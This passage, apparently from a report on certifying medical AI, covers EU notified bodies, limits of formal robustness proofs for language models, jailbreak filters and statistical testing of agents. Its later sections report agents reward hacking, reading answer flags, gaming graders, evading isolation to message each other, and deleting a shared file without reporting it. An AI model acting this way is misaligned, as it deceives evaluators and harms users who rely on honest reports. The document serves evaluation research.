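The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. A body that asked for tests on 5,000 X-rays could lose clients to one that accepted 200. The rules on independence, supervision by national authorities and the ban on parallel applications all counter this pressure. They do more to stop a manufacturer from trying other bodies after a refusal than from choosing a lenient one in the first place.

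The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group had asked notified bodies for shared guidance, and the questionnaire was part of their response. Common questions help to some extent, but bodies that ask the same question can accept different answers. One may accept 5 degrees as a well-founded limit because two radiologists chose it, while another may want a failure rate for each angle. The most direct way to measure such differences would be to send the same technical file to several bodies and compare their decisions. For AI systems, the organisers could also plant a known fault, such as a network whose label changes at 2.5 degrees, and count how many bodies find it.

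Sampling also limits the review, because a notified body may certify the X-ray device without reading its technical file. It can read the file during later surveillance, but hospitals may already be using the device.

Team-NB responds to doubts about competence by saying that its members and the manufacturers already have substantial experience with AI in medical devices. It expects the difficulties under the AI Act to be mainly administrative and legal. This is plausible for clinical studies, quality audits and software documentation, which resemble work the bodies have long done, but less convincing for adaptive attacks and formal verification, which the questionnaire does not mention. Team-NB and IG-NB acknowledge that manufacturers find it harder to demonstrate conformity for machine learning than for software with explicit rules.

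Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the Commission has proposed removing the five-year limit on medical device certificates and having notified bodies carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. Team-NB has suggested changes to the plan. For AI, tying reviews to risk could be an improvement, since five years is a long time for a network whose patients and scanners keep changing. But if the notified body considers a device low-risk, more than five years could pass before anyone outside the company looks at the robustness evidence again.

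### The Schmitt judgment

A scandal over breast implants led the EU's highest court to decide how thoroughly a notified body must check a manufacturer. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the company, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

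The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the facts in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that announced visits were enough as long as nothing aroused suspicion, and that the notified body's work was not meant to protect patients.

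The Court of Justice partly agreed, finding that under the medical device directive then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. Several parties had argued that these measures were optional and that the bodies should have broad discretion. The Court accepted that they needed some discretion but required them to act with due diligence and stay alert. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, a notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

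The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) states that notified bodies are involved to protect the end users of medical devices. The Court disagreed with the German appeal court on this point. Whether a patient can claim compensation from a careless notified body depends on national law.

The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive, is stricter and requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits for systems such as the stadium's face recognition, but none of them has to be unannounced. The Court's reasoning about alertness probably applies under the AI Act too, because it relied on the notified body's duty to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a product no longer complies, and the AI Act contains a similar duty.

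For the X-ray device, that duty would matter once there was a warning sign. If three hospitals reported that the label changed when patients leaned by 2 degrees, the notified body could not wait for the next scheduled audit. If a test report gave results for 3,000 patients but the log listed only 2,400, the body would have to ask about the other 600. Without such a sign, a body that carefully read a plausible but incorrect report might have met its obligations, even if an hour of testing would have exposed the error.

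A manufacturer could commit much the same fraud as PIP with software by having one network assessed and installing another, perhaps a compressed version that runs on a cheaper chip. The documentation would look correct, just as PIP's documents described the approved silicone. An auditor could check for this substitution more easily than for one in an implant, because a short program can calculate a fingerprint of the network file in a device taken from a hospital and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the manufacturer tested. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the manufacturer ensures that it delivers exactly the intended files in the intended version, but they do not ask the auditor to make this comparison.

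National courts have also disagreed about whether a notified body is liable when its assessment misses a fraud. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, which predates the Court of Justice's judgment, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. The German courts that had heard such cases by then had all decided the opposite. Because the Court of Justice left liability to national law, patients in different countries harmed by the same X-ray device could have different rights against the body that certified it.

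## Whether proofs of robustness extend to large language models

Suppose the X-ray manufacturer adds a large language model that generates a report from the classifier's label and the doctor's notes. A large language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Like the classifier's scores, these probabilities are a mathematical function of the input, so in principle someone could prove properties of them.

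The proofs for image classifiers relied on four conditions that are harder to meet for a language model. The inputs formed a set that a tool could analyse, the permitted changes did not alter the correct answer, someone knew that answer, and the network was small enough to analyse.

### A finite set of prompts

Limiting the length of prompts makes the set of possible prompts finite, which is all that ISO/IEC requires of a bounded domain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000</sup>, prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer checking a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try every input, so a length limit alone does not make a proof feasible.

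An X-ray classifier accepts far more images than that, but tools can still prove claims about them because pixel values lie on a scale. The range from 100 to 104 describes five similar shades of grey, and interval arithmetic can process all five at once. The main difficulty with language models is that token numbers are arbitrary labels. If token 5,001 is "lung" and token 5,002 is "Tuesday", a range of token numbers describes nothing useful.

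The model's first layer turns each token into a point in a continuous space, called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, an embedding consists of 768 numbers. A formal tool can put a box around these numbers and follow the box through the network, but almost every point in the box corresponds to no token, so no user could type it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes it typically allows are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest real token swap, so the only text inside such a box is the original. Such a proof gives some information about the model's stability, but it does not cover a single typing error or synonym.

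Another approach, called a Lipschitz bound, limits how fast the output can change anywhere. LipNeXt does this for images. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it suits language models badly, because the limit applies to distances between embeddings, not between texts, and it stops the model from shifting its attention sharply from one word to another. They propose approximating the model by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states. Their construction covers a one-layer model and starts from a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. Even with a maximum length of two, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require a table with about 10<sup>20</sup> entries.

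### Changes that preserve meaning

A robustness claim also needs a set of changes that should not affect the answer. For images, a small rotation usually qualifies. For text, the size of an edit is a poor guide, as these changes to "Give the patient the blood thinner tonight" show:

| New text | Size of the edit | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the patient the blood thinner tonigth | Two letters swapped | No |
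| Do not give the patient the blood thinner tonight | Two words added | Yes |
| This person should receive an anticoagulant this evening | Nearly every word replaced | No |

If a limit on the number of changed words is loose enough to include the paraphrase, it also includes the negation. Distances between embeddings have a similar flaw. Words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", often appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together.

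Researchers usually avoid the problem by listing the permitted substitutions. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a common method. For each word, a program finds the eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. A language model then removes substitutes that make the sentence much less likely. This list becomes the specification, so a proof covers any bad synonyms on it and leaves out any good ones the program missed.

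Whether a substitution is harmless also depends on the task. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives examples of replacing "made" with "delivered" and "best" with "better" in a film review, which should not change the reviewer's overall opinion. But a hospital pharmacy may have made a drug and not yet delivered it. A developer can list harmless substitutions for film reviews, but a general-purpose model may receive a film review and a drug order in the same conversation.

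### An answer to compare with

A language model that writes reports can give many acceptable answers. If a typing error in the notes changes the model's report from "No collapsed lung" to "Both lungs are fully expanded", a test that requires identical output would count the change as a failure, even though both sentences are correct. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes the same problem for guarantees against poisoned training data. Methods designed for classifiers treat every alternative to the expected token as harmful, and changing one token also changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

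A developer can also write a rule that every acceptable answer must follow, instead of comparing two answers. A simple rule might require the report to contain the patient's number. For broader rules, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use an "oracle", a program that reads the complete response and returns pass or fail. They acknowledge that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen program. If a toxicity detector misses an insult, a proof based on that detector will count the insult as acceptable.

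This difficulty largely disappears if the model only sorts reports into "urgent" and "routine", because there are two possible answers and a doctor can say which is right. Most early proofs for language concern this kind of classifier.

### Attention and the size of the network

Most large language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the network calculates a score for every token it may use, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from those tokens. It calculates each score by multiplying numbers that come from two tokens. In a simple image network, uncertain values are multiplied only by fixed weights, but in attention they are multiplied by each other. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says that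 such operations make verification "extremely difficult".

Verification tools can use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a tool has shown that the weights on three words lie between 0.45 and 0.65, between 0.20 and 0.45, and between 0.15 and 0.25. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two words to tie at 0.45. But the third weight is at least 0.15, so when the first is 0.45, the second can be at most 0.40. The first word therefore always gets the most attention. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove claims that they could not prove from the separate ranges alone.

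*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyzes the worst case for a single attention head, one of the units that perform this operation in parallel. When two tokens can vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem quickly. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always get within 0.5% of the output's range once the scores vary by a moderate amount. But if an attacker must choose each token from an explicit list, the exact worst case for one head can be found quickly, even when there are too many combinations to try. This is encouraging for claims about synonyms, but the exact method covers only one head at a time, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers.

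The number of weights is only part of the problem. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) reports completing a precise form of abstract interpretation on the image network VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. None of the older implementations completed a network with more than about 968,000. VGG-16 has no attention, though it has slightly more weights than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small.

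Memory is also a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways of splitting a verification task between two graphics processors. The first cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes but gave much looser bounds for deeper networks. The second gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

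### Proofs about text classifiers

The first method for verifying transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They trained networks of one to three layers to label reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they proved a sentence of this form: "If the embedding of this one word moves by at most *r*, the label stays the same." They then searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that did change the label. These are the averages for ten reviews of up to 32 words from the website Yelp:

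| Layers | Proved *r* | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label | Share of that distance proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The deeper networks were about as robust to real word swaps as the one-layer network, so the decline comes mainly from looser proofs. Shi and colleagues did not try to verify BERT, a language model widely used at the time, because it was too difficult for the methods available.

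In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) proved a more useful claim for particular texts, that replacing any or all of the words with listed synonyms does not change the label. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9<sup>20</sup> versions, about 10<sup>19</sup>. For the texts they studied, checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as the proof. They also report proving robustness over embedding distances 28 times larger on average than the previous best method did.

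Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) had already applied randomised smoothing to BERT in *SAFER*. They replaced words in a review with random synonyms many times and took a majority vote over BERT's labels. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, they guarantee that no choice of listed synonyms changes the outcome of the vote. As with images, the guarantee covers the voting system and not a single run of BERT.

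More recent work on large language models sometimes uses "certified" for a weaker claim. In *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), a certificate for one example guarantees that the model fails on no more than a given fraction of that example's altered versions, which was 10% in one experiment. Even by this weaker standard, the original models could be certified only for certain tasks and "to a limited extent".

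### Proofs about the inside of GPT-2

The newest work on embeddings reaches GPT-2 small, but mostly concerns individual attention heads. Ataei's bounds can show that if every token's vector moves by at most 0.1% of its length, a head's output in a given direction cannot exceed a certain value. In tests on prompts of 19 to 22 tokens, the bound was within 1% of the output's range in 54% of cases with movements of 0.1%, but in only 7% with movements of 1%. A bound on one head does not determine which word the model will write.

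Zhang and colleagues examined two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. For one head, they proved that the most-attended token would stay the same on all 60 test prompts if each embedding value changed by up to 0.0005. For the other, they could prove this on only one prompt. These results might help a developer decide which heads to remove from a model, but a hospital could not infer from them that a typing error in a doctor's notes is harmless.

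They also followed changes through all of GPT-2 small. Beyond the first layer, their practical method estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks across GPT-2 and the much smaller BERT-tiny, but a sampled estimate is not a mathematical guarantee. Their fallback method uses a proven but looser limit. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random tests suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

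### Proofs about a single prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues obtained strict bounds for much larger models, but on a different quantity, the probability that the model gives an acceptable response to a fixed prompt. Their tool BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs the oracle on each complete response. Suppose responses with a total probability of 55% have passed, responses with 25% have failed, and the remaining 20% is unexplored. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 55% and 75%. With a limit of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10<sup>160</sup> possible responses, but BEAVER can leave most of them unexplored because their combined probability is small and is counted as unresolved.

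The tool calls a prompt "safe" if the response passes with a probability of at least 90%, and "risky" if the probability is lower. Wadhwa and colleagues tested 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with instructions meant to provoke a bad response:

| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / undecided | Non-toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
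| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The result is an advance because the bounds are strict and hold for a model with 70 billion parameters. A prompt in the "safe" column is one for which the oracle accepts the model's answer at least 90% of the time, provided that the model receives that exact prompt, answers in at most 32 tokens and samples from its unmodified probabilities. The model may still give an unacceptable answer up to one time in ten.

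The sentence also covers only one exact prompt, so it is not a robustness claim in the usual sense. If a user adds a comma, the calculation has to start again. Wadhwa and colleagues cover larger sets of prompts by drawing a random sample, which makes the overall result statistical. The limit of 32 tokens, roughly 25 English words, is too short for most radiology reports, and the computation needed grows with length.

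### Guarantees for filters

Developers can also leave the language model unverified and prove something about a filter that checks each prompt first. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to attacks that add apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. A suffix of 20 such tokens could reduce the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 handled correctly to 16%. The added tokens need not look natural, so a list of synonyms offers no protection.

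The erase-and-check procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with its last token removed, its last two removed, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If an attacker added up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the versions is the original request. This proves that if the filter flags a request, erase-and-check also flags that request followed by any 20 or fewer tokens. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's size or structure.

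On a public collection of harmful requests, a filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92%, and a smaller network trained for the task flagged 100%. The theorem guarantees at least the same rates when an attacker adds a suffix to those requests, but the rates were measured on only one collection. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it does not ensure that harmless prompts are labelled correctly. The procedure could flag "How do I build a bomb shelter?" because erasing "shelter" leaves a question about building a bomb, although in tests it labelled 97–98% of harmless prompts correctly.

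Protecting against tokens added in arbitrary places takes much more computation. For a 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens, the procedure would have to check 166,750 shortened versions. For 20 scattered tokens, there would be far too many versions to check.

A guarantee for the filter does not cover the language model's answers to the prompts that pass. The model could still write an incorrect radiology report in response to a harmless request. And if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, as Wadhwa and colleagues note.

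### Tool interfaces and generated code

If the hospital lets the language model order follow-up scans, the developer can put a short conventional program between the model and the ordering system. The program might reject orders for any patient other than the current one and allow at most one scan per patient per day. The developer could then prove that no output from the model can get a second scan for the same patient through this program on the same day. The proof treats the model's output as arbitrary text, so it still holds if someone attacks or retrains the model.

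Such a proof establishes a limit on the damage the model can do but does not show that the model makes good decisions. The model could order an unnecessary scan every day or never order any scans, and the proof would still be valid. The proof also assumes that the model has no other way to order scans.

If a language model writes software, the developer can prove properties of the finished program instead of the model. For example, a proof that a dose calculator never exceeds a stated maximum dose is equally valid whether a person or a model wrote the calculator, but it does not cover the next program the model writes. No method can decide for every program whether it is secure, but a developer can choose to run only programs that come with a proof. Wadhwa and colleagues' oracle for secure code gives much weaker assurance than a proof because it looks for known insecure patterns.

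### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to the effects of AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. Their proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. In the study of aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the world model was a set of assumptions about how aircraft move, and the specification was that they never collide.

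In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this has "just moved" the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and addressing it directly.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, argues in more detail for being "extremely skeptical" of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a verifier would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving that no patient comes to harm from the radiology report would require a model of the disease, the patient's body and the doctor's reaction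 to the wording.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the position paper's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques on record. Supporters reply that a verifier need not deliver certainty, because a proven upper limit on the probability of harm would also count. Some also argue that current engineering standards will not be enough once powerful AI systems search for weaknesses in infrastructure, because only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

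The disagreement is partly about which properties matter. The critics' objection is weak for a program that limits scan orders, because the world model can be little more than a description of the ordering system. It is much stronger for a property such as "the report does not mislead the doctor". Proving a limit on the probability of harm does not remove the objection, because the probability comes from the same world model. If that model leaves out a common misunderstanding among doctors, the limit could be far too low. Supporters would therefore have to show either that some useful safety properties have world models simple enough to check, or that people can build and test much richer models than they have so far.

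### AI-written proofs

AI is already reducing the work needed to build verification tools, as with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. AI can also write proofs in a formal language, where a small program checks every step, so the developer has to trust the checker but not the AI. Requiring a proof with each piece of generated code becomes more practical because the AI can write both.

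Making proofs easier to produce does not help when the claim is false. BEAVER showed that Llama 3.3 was risky on 279 of 300 toxicity prompts, so no human or AI could prove that it was safe on those 279. Ataei's hardness result also applies to any fast method, including one that an AI invents, but it concerns the worst cases, and many practical problems may be easier.

A proof checker also cannot verify that a specification expresses what people want. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that sorts patients by urgency but specifies only that the output be in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The hospital also needed to require that every patient appear exactly once.

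An AI could help find this mistake by looking for absurd programs that satisfy the specification. It could also suggest paraphrases for a robustness claim and point out pairs that doctors might interpret differently. That would make specifications easier to write and test, but doctors would still have to decide which differences in wording matter.

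## Whether statistical tests extend to general-purpose models and agents

The X-ray manufacturer can test the language model that writes its radiology reports by running it on a sample of doctors' notes and counting the bad reports. If there are none, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, as it did for the X-ray classifier.

The bound is valid only if the test notes resemble the notes in use, the trials are independent, the tester can recognise a bad report, the system stays the same, and it behaves the same way under test as in use. The X-ray classifier nearly meets all these conditions. A general-purpose model is further from meeting them because people can use it for almost any task. An agent is further still because it works in many steps and can use other software.

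### Choosing the prompts

The manufacturer knows what its model is for, so it can collect notes from the hospitals that will use it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such population to sample. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of requests to summarise a text and on 5% of questions about medicines. If 2% of a company's requests concern medicines and the rest are summaries, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. In a hospital where the share about medicines is 60%, the rate is about 3%.

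The developer can fix much of this by publishing a separate failure rate for each kind of request, so that customers can weight the rates by their own use. This requires a large enough sample of each kind, and the rates still do not cover uses that nobody listed.

A developer can also define its own distribution, usually with a program that generates prompts. For example, it might take one doctor's note and add typing errors at random. If 29 random versions produce no failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 10% of the versions the program can generate. If one version fails, the developer needs a total of 46 versions to make the same claim. Real doctors may make different typing errors, so the bound applies to their notes only to the extent that the program imitates those errors well.

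BEAVER, the tool that classed prompts as safe or risky, found 142 of 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task and left 104 undecided. If the 300 are a random sample of a larger set, such a bound puts the share of safe prompts in that set between about 42% and 86%, at 95% confidence. The lower figure counts every undecided prompt as risky, and the upper figure counts them all as safe. Most of the range's width comes from the undecided prompts, so more computing time per prompt would narrow it much more than extra prompts would.

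The ISO/IEC Part 3 draft also recommends that, as far as practical, the content of test data be semantically independent of the training data, which is hard to achieve for language models. A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually cannot see the training data, and a test taken from the internet may have been part of that data. Writing new prompts and keeping them private solves this problem, but then outsiders cannot judge whether the prompts resemble their own use.

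### Trials that influence each other

Running the same note several times, like rotating the same X-ray, adds no independent trials, but the tester can allow for that by counting notes instead of reports. Agents that share information create a bigger problem, because one agent's failure can cause another's.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads among agents. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and learned that the experimenters would accept anything that passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour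 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Statisticians correct for such groups by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of agents, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similarly members of a group behave, from 0 (no more alike than agents from different groups) to 1 (identical). If 1,000 agents work in groups of 100 and ρ is 0.1, testing them provides about as much information as testing 92 independent agents.

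A simpler fix is to treat each group as one trial. Suppose a tester runs 30 separate networks of 256 agents and sees no cheating. Treating all 7,680 agents as independent would give an upper bound of 0.04% on the share of agents that cheat. Counting networks instead gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of networks in which any agent cheats, which sounds much weaker but is the claim the data support.

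Isolating the agents also makes the trials independent, as long as the isolation works. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. If customers will let the agents share a record, a test of isolated agents measures a different product from the one customers will use.

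### Deciding what counts as a failure

Because a radiology report can be right in many different wordings, the tester needs radiologists, a program or another language model to grade it.

Even a task with a single correct answer can be hard to score. In many cybersecurity exercises, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a secret string of characters, called a flag, which a program then checks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how 22 models obtained their flags on 23 tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

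CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two kinds of problem in its own tests of agents. It calls them solution contamination, where the agent obtains the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits the scoring. A pass therefore doesn't establish that the agent solved the task as intended.

Testers can find many of these cases by reviewing how the agent worked as well as what it produced. At scale they use a language model for this, which makes errors of its own. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared its automated monitor with cheating that people had identified by hand, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If testers know the monitor's error rates, they can correct the result:

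true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In this formula, *d* is the share of real cheating that the monitor detects, and *f* is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and never flags an honest run will report a true cheating rate of 5% as 4%. If it also flags 2% of honest runs, a measured rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 2.6%. The correction depends on having a representative set of known examples. People may find clumsy cheating more easily than subtle cheating, which would make the monitor seem better than it is.

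### Wording, settings and updates

Even when its weights are fixed, a language model's behaviour depends on the instructions that accompany the user's request, how the software picks each token, the tools available and anything the model has stored from earlier work. A failure rate therefore describes that whole configuration, not just the weights.

The wording of the instructions alone can change the result a great deal. Kouremetis ran every model on every task under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. However, four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. With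 only 23 runs per model and prompt, some of those increases could be due to chance, but the overall fall is too large to explain that way.

The sampling temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next word of a report should be "no", which has a probability of 99%, and the only alternative is "a", which would reverse the diagnosis:

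| Temperature | Chance of the wrong word |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% |

A test at a temperature of 0.5 would greatly underestimate the errors of a product that runs at 1. But lowering the temperature does not always reduce errors. If the model assigns the wrong word a higher probability than the right one, a low temperature makes the error almost certain.

Updates also change the system. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on one set of tests, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The rate could as easily have risen, and a hospital whose supplier replaced the model would not know until someone repeated the test. Memory can also change an agent's behavior without any update. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared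 with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

The manufacturer can address these problems by fixing the model version, the instructions, the temperature and the list of tools, stating them in the claim, and repeating the test whenever one of them changes. It can also clear the model's memory before each report, or test the model with the kind of history it will accumulate in use. These measures work for a radiology product whose manufacturer controls the settings, but the developer of a general-purpose model leaves most of those settings to its customers.

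### An attacker with many attempts

A low failure rate provides less assurance when an attacker can keep trying to cause a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides real rates to put into the formula. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their safety rules. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per message was 0.3% against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The average was 2.8%. If attempts were independent, these rates would give:

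| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Judging by the competition's totals, real attempts do not follow this pattern closely. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. If every message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly every participant would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did, averaging 133 successes each. Many participants probably gave up early, and some were much more skilled than others. The average rate therefore overestimates the risk from a casual user and underestimates the risk from an expert.

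An attacker also learns from failures and can copy what worked for someone else. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that in an earlier Gray Swan competition, between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. An attacker can practise on one model and then use the successful attacks on another, which makes limits on attempts per account less effective. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, and Zou warns that tests with fixed attacks create a false sense of security.

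Testers can make their results more useful by reporting the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, along with the attackers' skill, time and access. A hospital would learn more from "fewer than 5% of experienced attackers succeeded within 1,000 messages" than from a rate per message, although the result would apply only to the attackers tested.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates support

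Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. For each of 20 models, it lists the average share of runs in which the model cheated, over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

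| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For a claim about similar scenarios, the sample size is closer to the number of scenarios, 25, than to the number of runs. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of scenarios like these, at 95% confidence.

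The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be sampling error. If the scenarios are a random sample of similar ones, the 62-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points even in the worst case for precision, where each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario. The order in the middle is less certain. Faisal's range for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, ends just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, which has its own margin of error. Because both models faced the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario might settle their order.

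In late 2026, Gray Swan tested specific versions and settings of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 25 scenarios. By its definition of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The strongest conclusion these data support is roughly that, with the same versions and settings, GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably also cheat less in other scenarios of the same kind. A buyer choosing between these two models has good reason to use this conclusion.

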